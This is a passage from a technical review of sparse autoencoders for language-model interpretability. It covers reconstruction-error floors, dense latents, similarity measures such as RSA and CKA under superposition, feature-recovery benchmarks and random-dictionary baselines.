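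Leaving out the nonlinear part of the error also worsens the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately, the network's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The one-pass encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with an iterative algorithm reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

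### A floor under the error

If the nonlinear error stays constant, adding atoms should eventually stop helping. Gao and colleagues had already found that the reconstruction error of their SAEs followed a power law in the number of atoms plus a constant. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form, which Shi and colleagues give as

unexplained fraction = 0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317),

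where m is the number of atoms. The formula gives 0.31 for 16,384 atoms and 0.22 for a million, and never falls below 0.186. Halving the part above the floor takes about nine times as many atoms.

Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain an unstructured, noise-like component, and they tried SAEs on Gaussian noise for comparison. With m atoms, the error fell roughly as m^(−0.04) on the noise and as m^(−0.26) on activations from GPT-2 small. Ten times as many atoms would therefore cut the error by about 9% on the noise and 45% on the activations. The error from a noise-like component would shrink so slowly that it would look constant.

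The fitted floor is an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes researchers have trained, and it can't hold at every size, since one atom per activation would allow exact reconstruction. An L1 penalty can create a floor that persists, because it causes shrinkage however many atoms there are. Dorrell shows that even with unlimited atoms, an optimal dictionary may leave an error of up to λ/2 on each activation, which is the gap between 5 and 4.5 in the earlier example. But the SAEs behind these two curves enforce sparsity in other ways, so L1 shrinkage can't explain their floors.

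Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features absent from the dictionary, a dense component that doesn't fit in any low-dimensional subspace, and mistakes the SAE makes in approximating the features it has learned. In their model, only the error from absent features shrinks much as the dictionary grows. The fitted floor on the total error lies above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in a huge SAE, which they attribute to the dense component.

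To test whether regression can separate these sources, they used reconstructions, whose features they knew, as artificial activations. They hid some of the atoms, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate mistakes. The estimates correlated with the true amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, even without noise. How well it separates the sources in a real network therefore depends on whether the network's unknown features resemble the atoms of an SAE.

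### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors disturb a network more than their size would suggest. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) repeated the test on OpenLLaMA-3B and found a ratio of 3. Gurnee called the errors "pathological", and the result suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the network needs.

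Lee and Heimersheim argued that the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random error therefore lies largely in directions where activations vary little, and the network may be less sensitive to changes in those directions.

They tried two more realistic perturbations: the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, and the difference between two random vectors drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations. Earlier work had instead moved an activation towards another one, but this partly subtracts the original activation, which does a lot of damage by itself.

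At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the covariance-matched perturbations changed the predictions almost exactly as much as SAE errors of the same size. Both kinds of perturbation generally matched the effect of SAE errors more closely than Gurnee's random points did, although the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues write that the effect disappears with the better baseline, but a gap remains at some layers. Still, most of the apparent pathology seems to have come from the choice of baseline.

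SAE errors are more damaging than noise spread evenly over all directions because they are concentrated where activations vary, so a small squared error can understate the damage. Covariance-matched random vectors, which contained no features by design, did about as much damage as differences between real activations, so the damage doesn't show that SAE errors consist of unlearned features.

### What the remainder could be

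*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for SAE error. The SAEs might be badly trained or allow too few active atoms, some of the signal might be dense, or the assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. Later experiments have tested some of these ideas, with mixed results.

Rare features missing from the SAE almost certainly account for part of the error. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million atoms had features for only about 60% of them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby reasoned that an SAE trained on a single subject would have room for such details. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance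 at every L0, and their errors were less linearly predictable, as we would expect if much of the linear error came from missing features.

The comparison favored the medical SAEs because they had trained on the same kind of text, mostly multiple-choice exam questions in one format. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But they also report that, even with the best linear prediction of the error added to each reconstruction, the medical SAEs left a larger share of the activations' variance unexplained. If so, the nonlinear part of the error grew even as the total fell, so the comparison doesn't suggest that specialization removes it.

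There is also good evidence for dense signals. Dorrell's analysis of opposite pairs left open what dense atoms, which are active on a large share of tokens, do. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training creates dense atoms regardless of the data. They took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense atoms from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense atoms. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense atoms, dense atoms still appeared. Dense atoms must therefore come from something in the activations.

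Some of these atoms have a clear function. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, which a model could use at every token. Another group, in layer 25, promotes or suppresses next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A third group lies in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these made the model's predictions more confident, mainly through the normalisation step before the output.

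Some dense atoms in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the text. In one passage, one atom of an opposite pair was active for facts about a casino and the other for the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed activations towards one atom or the other, then used a language model to judge which atom's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the result was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere. If this interpretation is right, a fixed label for each atom would misdescribe these directions, even though the SAE found them.

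Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense atoms and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense atoms are part of the reconstruction, so they aren't direct evidence about the error. But they make it more plausible that the error has a dense part, since a dense signal spread over many dimensions would need more active atoms than a sparse code allows.

Interactions between features have much weaker support. Claflin proposes that activations also encode how concepts combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" adds something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". A sum with one fixed direction per feature has no term for this. Claflin trained a model to predict an SAE's error from its feature coefficients and the products of pairs of them. This reduced the error by 23%, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of that reduction, or roughly 1% of the original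 error.

The other 95.5% came from terms linear in the coefficients, which aren't evidence of interactions. Adding a linear function of the code to the reconstruction is the same as changing the decoder, so the gain suggests the decoder was a poor fit for the codes. One possible reason is that Claflin kept only the 250 largest coefficients of an SAE that normally used 1,024. The correction also lowered the ratio in Gurnee's test from 3 to 2.1, again almost entirely through the linear terms, but Claflin didn't try the more realistic baselines.

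Curved concepts could also contribute, because a few straight atoms can only approximate a curve. But more atoms can approximate it more closely, so curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent error, as Shi and colleagues point out.

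## Comparing similarities between inputs before and after decomposition

Even if a dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, its codes might not preserve the distances and angles between activations, as in the earlier example of (3, 4) and (4, 3). Real comparisons involve thousands of inputs, and the codes have far more entries than the activations. Researchers therefore use scores that summarise many similarities at once and can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

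### Three ways to compare similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two representations of the same set of inputs, such as their activations and their codes. For each representation, researchers make a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs. They then correlate the two tables, counting each pair once and leaving out each input's similarity to itself. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) explain in *Binary Sparse Codes* that this works even when no entry of one representation corresponds to any entry of the other.

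Suppose the inputs are "dog", "wolf" and "car". In the activations, dog and wolf have a similarity of 0.9, dog and car 0.2, and wolf and car 0.1. In the codes, the same pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is 0.997, although the similarity of dog and wolf has nearly halved. RSA measures how well the codes preserve relative similarities and ignores their absolute size. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on how the pairs are ordered by similarity and is 1 here. Researchers also differ in whether they measure similarity by inner products, cosines or distances, so RSA scores from different papers are often not comparable.

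Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average from each representation. It then computes the Gram matrix of each, K and L, and takes the cosine between them as if each were one long vector:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

The sums in CKA include the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses CKA to compare parts of a transformer and notes that rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged. But CKA gives most weight to directions of high variance. The reconstruction in the earlier example, which keeps only the direction with 99% of the variance, has a CKA of 0.99995 with the activations.

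Nearest-neighbour overlap lists the k inputs most similar to each input in both representations, then averages the fraction that the two lists have in common over all inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours for k = 10 and about 10% for k = 100. The score does not depend on the order within each list or on anything outside it. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies a related score, CKNNA, to image activations and their SAE codes.

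### What similarity tables leave out

These scores capture only relations between inputs, but later layers use the activations themselves. If we rotate (3, 4) and (4, 3) by 90 degrees, they become (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). Their cosine similarity is still 0.96, but a later layer that uses the first coordinate of the first vector would get −4 instead of 3. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that reconstructions with exactly the same inner products as the activations can differ from them only by a rotation or reflection. Its training objective is meant to preserve what simple readouts can extract, but it also keeps the usual squared error because the later layers would not work on rotated activations.

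The tables also leave out what a network would learn. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can have identical activations and still require perpendicular changes to the network's output layer. For a single example, the change to a linear output layer is the product of the activation a and the output error e, so the inner product of two such changes is (a·a′)(e·e′). If the tasks use separate sets of labels, e·e′ can be zero however similar the activations are. In Sweeney's experiment with language-model tasks that shared prompts but had different answer words, choosing which task to train on first by activation similarity gave the best choice 20% of the time, which is chance, compared with 66.7% for a measure that included the errors.

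### Why identical features can give different similarities

RSA can also give a low score to two networks that represent exactly the same features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out why. Let z contain the strengths of n features in an input, and let the activation be y = Az, where each column of A is the direction of one feature. The activation has m dimensions, fewer than n. The inner product of the activations for inputs i and j is then

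y_i · y_j = z_iᵀAᵀAz_j = z_iᵀGz_j, where G = AᵀA.

G is the Gram matrix of the feature directions. If the directions were orthonormal, G would be the identity matrix, and any two inputs would be as similar in their activations as in their feature values. In superposition, some directions are not orthogonal, so two inputs that share no features can have similar or opposed activations.

Suppose that two networks represent the same features with different matrices, A_a and A_b. Liu and colleagues assume that the feature strengths average zero, have a variance of one and are uncorrelated, and that the inputs are independent. The average similarity in each table is then zero, so the covariance between the tables is the average of

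(z_iᵀG_a z_j)(z_jᵀG_b z_i).

Averaging over z_j turns z_j z_jᵀ into the identity matrix, which leaves z_iᵀG_aG_b z_i. Averaging over z_i gives Tr(G_aG_b), the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two Gram matrices. By the same argument, the variance of each table is Tr(G²). With many inputs, therefore,

RSA ≈ Tr(G_aG_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)).

This is the cosine between the two Gram matrices. It depends on how the networks arrange their feature directions, but no longer on the feature strengths. Linear CKA approaches the same value.

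For example, take three features in two dimensions. One network places them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The Gram matrices are

G_a = [1, −0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1, −0.5; −0.5, −0.5, 1]

G_b = [1, 0, −1; 0, 1, 0; −1, 0, 1],

with semicolons between rows. The diagonal entries contribute 3 to Tr(G_aG_b). The only other contribution comes from the first and third features, which overlap by −0.5 in one network and −1 in the other. This adds 0.5 twice, for a total of 4. The squared entries sum to 4.5 for G_a and 5 for G_b, so RSA is 4/√22.5, or about 0.84, although the two networks have the same features.

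The score can be much lower in larger networks. If the entries of A_a and A_b are independent draws from a normal distribution, the ratio of the expected values is m/(m + n + 1), or roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks with 1,000 shared features and 50 dimensions would have an RSA of about 0.05. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active at a time, and the scores closely matched their formulas.

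A low score like this is possible even if neither network has lost information. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that k active features out of n can be recovered from k ln(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 8 active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 dimensions.

The low scores result from the two networks representing features in unrelated directions, as well as from superposition. When m equals n, every feature could have its own perpendicular direction, but the formula still gives about 0.5 because random directions overlap.

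RSA and CKA can even give a higher score to a pair of networks that shares fewer features. Suppose two networks have 150 dimensions and 1,000 features each, but share only 700. If the feature directions are random, the expected score is about 0.09, nearly twice that of the 50-dimensional pair that shares all 1,000. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where they varied the feature overlap from 70% to 100% and compressed one network by different amounts.

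### Do sparse codes keep similar inputs close?

The same algebra applies to an SAE, with the decoder in the role of A. After subtracting the decoder's offset, the inner product of two reconstructions is

x̂_i · x̂_j = Σ_a z_ia z_ja + Σ_(a≠b) z_ia z_jb (d_a · d_b),

where d_a is atom a and has length one. The first sum is the similarity of the codes and counts only atoms that both inputs use. The second comes from the overlap between different atoms, which the codes on their own don't contain.

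A perfect code can therefore have a low RSA with the activations, so a low score doesn't show that a code is bad. The network with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees has an RSA of 3/√13.5, or 0.82, with its own true features (replacing G_b with the identity matrix). For random directions the score is roughly √(m/(m + n + 1)), or 0.22 with 1,000 features in 50 dimensions.

The second sum can also contain similarities that matter. After feature splitting, for example, two closely related inputs may activate different atoms that point in nearly the same direction. The inputs' reconstructions remain similar, but their codes have a similarity of zero. If every activation had its own atom, the codes of any two activations would have a similarity of zero.

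The reconstruction error does not penalise this, as Ramos and colleagues point out. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) reviews training penalties meant to correct it. One of them, SPAE, penalises variation in log(d_Z/d_X) across pairs of inputs, where d_Z is the distance between the two codes and d_X the distance between the inputs. A weakness of SPAE is that distances between points tend to become nearly equal in high dimensions, so the penalty mostly pushes all the codes to be equally far apart.

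In experiments, sparse codes have only partly preserved the similarities between inputs. Ramos and colleagues encoded 1,000 images of handwritten digits with several methods, each using 16 active entries out of 1,024. Dictionary learning, the method closest to an SAE, preserved similarity worse than any other trained method on every measure they tried. They attribute this to the last step, in which they recorded the positions of the 16 largest coefficients but not their values.

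*ISBC* (2026) also uses codes that record only whether each entry is on or off, here for text. Over 100,000 pairs of documents, the distances between codes partly followed the order of the distances between the original vectors, more closely for cosine than for Euclidean distance. Neighbouring documents tended to have the same code, but less often when the codes were wider, much as we would expect from splitting.

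*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measures similarity by the overlap between the sets of atoms that two inputs activate. This overlap agreed with human judgements of conceptual similarity in much the same pattern as cosine similarity, but more weakly. All three works discard how strongly each entry is active, so ordinary SAE codes may well preserve more.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared language-model activations with full SAE codes in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, but their comparison is harder to interpret. They took activations from GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for text about months, weekdays and chemical elements. They found clusters in the activations and in the codes, then shifted, scaled and rotated one set of cluster centres to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays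 and 0.40 to 0.63 for months and elements, where 0 would be a perfect fit.

This could mean that the SAEs considerably rearranged the concepts in the longer lists. But before clustering, the team reduced both representations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can badly distort longer distances. The activations and the codes also had different numbers of clusters in eight of the nine cases, so it isn't obvious which cluster centres should be matched with each other.

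### Comparing two networks through their codes

If superposition hides the features that two networks share, the networks' codes should be easier to match than their activations. Liu and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. In this test they used linear regression instead of RSA, measuring how well one representation predicts another.

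When Liu and colleagues trained encoders with access to the true features, the codes from one system predicted the activations of the other almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions for recovery. Prediction from the activations themselves got worse as compression increased. SAEs trained only on activations came fairly close to those encoders, though Liu and colleagues helped them by supplying the correct numbers of atoms and active features.

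Liu and colleagues then compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of image models, on 50,000 images. For most pairs, the codes from one model predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. They take this as a sign of superposition in real networks.

This is weak evidence because the SAEs for each pair of models were trained jointly, and each model's code had to reconstruct the other model's activations as well as its own. The test therefore measured something close to what the codes were trained for. A nonlinear encoder trained to predict another model's activations could easily beat a linear regression on raw activations even if neither model used superposition. The abstract also mentions language models, but all the experiments on pretrained networks use image models.

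In an earlier experiment, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) trained its SAEs separately and compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Its main score, soft matching, pairs units in one network with the most correlated units in the other. Unlike RSA, this score changes when a representation rotates. For example, a neuron that mixes three independent features equally has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a neuron that represents one of them.

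In toy networks with 64 possible features, replacing neurons with SAE codes greatly improved the match for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but worsened it for networks with 8, perhaps because the two networks had learned fewer features in common. In larger image networks, the match improved at both layers tested in a vision transformer and at a deep layer of ResNet50, but worsened at an intermediate layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that features at that layer may be simple enough to need little superposition, in which case the SAE adds errors without much benefit.

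Longon and colleagues' regression results were mixed. Codes from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, in line with the DINO and CLIP results. Codes also improved predictions of human brain responses to images, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. But predicting one network's codes from the other's gave lower scores than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, this should have been the easiest prediction. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to errors accumulating from two imperfect SAEs. The two networks might also have had partly different features.

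Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, took 30 representations of captioned photographs from text, image and combined models, including language models that received only the captions. They trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 atoms on each. They then drew samples of 1,000 items and checked whether an item had the same neighbours in two models.

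With 10 neighbours, the overlap was higher for codes than for activations in most pairs of models, especially when one model worked with images and the other with text. The increase was small between language models, whose activations already agreed closely. With 100 neighbours, the overlap was consistently lower for codes than for activations.

Bangachev and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing local from global similarity. In their model, two inputs that share many features are close in any network whose feature directions overlap little. Similarities between more distant inputs can differ between networks because they depend on the strengths each network gives its features and on the remaining overlap. The 100 nearest neighbours among 1,000 items include some fairly distant ones.

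The codes themselves may also be a cause. All inputs that share no active atom with a given input have a similarity of zero to it, so they can't be ranked as its neighbours. If 32 active atoms were spread evenly and independently over 16,384, two codes would share only 0.06 atoms on average. Real codes share more, but a list of 100 neighbours could still include many arbitrary choices. Bangachev and colleagues also removed atoms that were active on more than 10% of inputs, because they thought such atoms were unlikely to represent single concepts. But these dense atoms can carry real signals, and broad similarities between inputs may depend on them.

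The improvement with 10 neighbours may not come entirely from sparsity. Subtracting the average activation and rescaling each activation to length one was enough on its own to make nearly all pairs of models more alike. An SAE also subtracts a learned offset before encoding, so some of the gain could come from that subtraction. Comparing the codes with centred activations would help separate its effect from that of sparsity.

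Bangachev and colleagues chose not to interpret CKA for the codes, because the codes are sparse and never negative, which affects their geometry whatever they represent. Sparsity alone can make CKA misleadingly high. Suppose two networks each have an SAE that gives every input its own atom with a coefficient of 1. Both Gram matrices then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA is 1, the maximum, even if the networks' activations have nothing in common.

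### Which similarities should count as correct

Researchers should compare activations with reconstructions to test whether a dictionary preserves a network's internal geometry. To test whether two networks share features, they should ideally compare the feature strengths themselves, but in a trained network the best available substitute is the codes, which have all the defects of the SAE that produced them. RSA between activations and codes mixes these two questions, because the code can lower the score either by correctly removing interference or by separating inputs that belong together.

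Liu and colleagues treat the Gram matrix as part of how a network encodes its features, that we should set aside to see what the network represents. This is reasonable if the atoms overlap only because the network has to fit more directions than the space has dimensions. But the directions for "dog" and "wolf" might be close because the network processes the two similarly, and then the overlap is part of what it has learned. One way to tell is to compare the angles between atoms with the atoms' effects on the network's output. Until we know, we should keep a code together with its atoms, because the code alone omits their overlaps.

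Even choosing a distance requires judging which differences matter. Ramos and colleagues give the example of a distance that ignores rotation, which would make a 6 identical to a 9. Cosine similarity ignores the length of activations, so it would discard the "onion" features that depend on length.

If the overlaps were accidental, they should be unrelated across networks. There is a theoretical argument that they can be related. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks whose activations are related by linear maps at two adjacent layers. A ReLU unit puts a kink in the network's response where the unit's input crosses zero, and a linear map can neither create nor remove kinks. The units used for the task must therefore match one to one, apart from their scale. If a task requires 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80% of the layer's units match.

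For networks barely large enough for a hard task, then, different similarity measures should tend to agree. This conclusion is doubtful for large language models, which may be much larger than their tasks require. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, because no ReLU acts on its individual entries.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) measured something close to the relevant quantity. They applied RSA to the atoms of two SAEs instead of to inputs. They calculated the distance between every pair of atoms in each dictionary, then correlated the two sets of distances. For atoms of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the inner product, so this amounts to comparing the Gram matrices of the two dictionaries without their diagonals.

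Unlike inputs, atoms are not already matched across models, so Lan and colleagues paired each atom with the one in the other SAE whose activity on the same text correlated most with its own. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several atoms had the same partner. This left about 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons.

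For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. SVCCA finds combinations of coordinates that correlate strongly between the two sets of atoms, and it can stretch one set to fit the other. Matched atoms thus occupy similar subspaces in the two models, but the distances among atoms in one model agree only weakly with those in the other.

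The agreement also varied with the subject of the atoms. SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 pairs of emotion-related atoms from middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. For 21 pairs of country-related atoms from two generations of Gemma, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An RSA of 0.195 is well above what unrelated directions would produce, so the overlaps are not purely accidental. But it covers only a minority of atoms, chosen because they matched well, and the rest might agree less. Splitting and absorption could also have made the two dictionaries differ more than the networks do.

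## Tests against known features and random dictionaries

Two SAEs may make the same mistakes, so their dictionaries can agree and both be wrong. No one has a list of a trained language model's true features, so a direct test needs artificial activations. Researchers choose the feature directions, add a few together to make each activation, train an SAE on the results and check whether its atoms point along the chosen directions. For real networks, they can only run weaker tests, such as checking whether a trained dictionary does better than one with random parts.

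### Scoring recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, score each true direction f_i by its cosine similarity with the closest atom:

recovery(f_i) = max_j cos(f_i, d_j).

A score of 1 means that an atom points exactly along the feature, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Even a random dictionary scores above zero, since in 100 dimensions the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given feature.

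Under this score, one atom can count as the match for several features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the atoms are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both features score 0.71 by matching the first atom, although neither has its own atom. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by pairing features with atoms one to one and averaging the cosines, which gives 0.35 here. Neither score tests the encoder, so an atom that matches a feature but never fires still counts.

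### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions. Features occurred independently, with about 20 in each activation. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and an L0 of 20, so every design could have represented the correct dictionary.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them but still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

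The high explained variance is less surprising given how many atoms there are per dimension. If the closest atom has a cosine of 0.35 with an activation, using it removes 0.35², or 12%, of the squared length. By a rough calculation, 20 random atoms could remove about 90% if this step were repeated on the remainder. A one-pass encoder can't search this way, but Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their atoms one at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs had the highest explained variance of five designs but recovered the features poorly. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

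In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues gave the features very unequal frequencies, as in real text. The most common could occur in 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Frequent features are more likely to be recovered because an atom reduces the squared error only on activations that contain its feature. The reduction is roughly the feature's frequency times its average squared strength, so it is about 20,000 times as large for the most common feature as for the rarest. A count of recovered features can therefore make a dictionary look worse than it is. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the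 most common 43% for nearly 99%. A dictionary of common features may describe typical activations quite well, but it is unlikely to include a rare concept.

The test also had unusually few dimensions for its number of features. The compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed to recover 20 active features out of 3,200 is about 102, up to a constant factor, and the test had only 100. For the SAEs that the team trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 atoms and an L0 of 160, the same estimate is about 980, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. However, the synthetic features were independent of one another, which should have made them easier to find.

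Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger benchmark with correlated features and hierarchies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 atoms because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has atoms. They matched each atom to its closest feature and measured how well the atom's activity indicated that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

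The ranking of designs is less certain. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, despite poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two teams used different recovery scores, and their training settings may have differed too.

Imperfect atoms can still be much better than random ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the atoms of a trained TopK SAE as the starting point for a slower dictionary-learning algorithm on synthetic data. Recovery started at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. With random atoms, it started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

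### Do the usual measures detect poor recovery?

For real networks, researchers rely on indirect measures, many of them collected in the SAEBench test suite. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked some of these measures against the synthetic benchmark, where true recovery is known. On one measure, spurious correlation removal, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a dictionary made of the exact true features.

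Sparse probing did better. It picks the few atoms that best separate examples with a concept from examples without it, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those atoms. Scores generally rose with true recovery but soon came close to the maximum. With 16 atoms, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, while average recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check automatic explanations or causal edits this way, because synthetic features have no meaning in language.

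### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach that works on real networks. They trained SAEs with some parts held at random values and compared them with fully trained ones. If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, a high score doesn't prove that the atoms are the network's features.

They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
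- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when atoms fire stay random, while the thresholds and the atoms learn.

The SAEs were trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B over 500 million tokens. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, from layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single atom, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the code can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, such as changing the country of Paris to Japan while keeping its language as French.

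| | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

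In the interpretability test, a language model described 200 atoms from each SAE and then used each description to predict which texts would activate the atom. On Gemma, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of atoms scored above 0.7.

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAEs in probing but not in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder came close in editing but not in probing. When the classifier could use five atoms instead of one, the soft-frozen decoder fell further behind on Gemma (0.72 accuracy against 0.85).

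The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered both models, two layers of Gemma and two SAE designs. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE was trained only three times.

The editing scores for Llama provide very little evidence either way. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but its editing score was 0.485, close to the fully trained version's 0.527. On layer 12 of Gemma, trained SAEs clearly beat 0.5, but the frozen decoder scored 0.55, only slightly better than an edit that does nothing.

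### How random are the baselines?

When the decoder is frozen, its atoms are random, but the encoder can still learn to respond to meaningful properties, and probing uses only the encoder's output. A frozen encoder has random response directions, but it applies them to a trained network's activations. If the network represents sentiment, for instance, many random directions will correlate with it slightly, and some of the tens of thousands will correlate more strongly.

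Atoms in the soft-frozen decoder can still move substantially toward true features. At the limit of the constraint, an atom is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. An atom that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which is within the range of average recovery for fully trained SAEs in Chanin's synthetic test.

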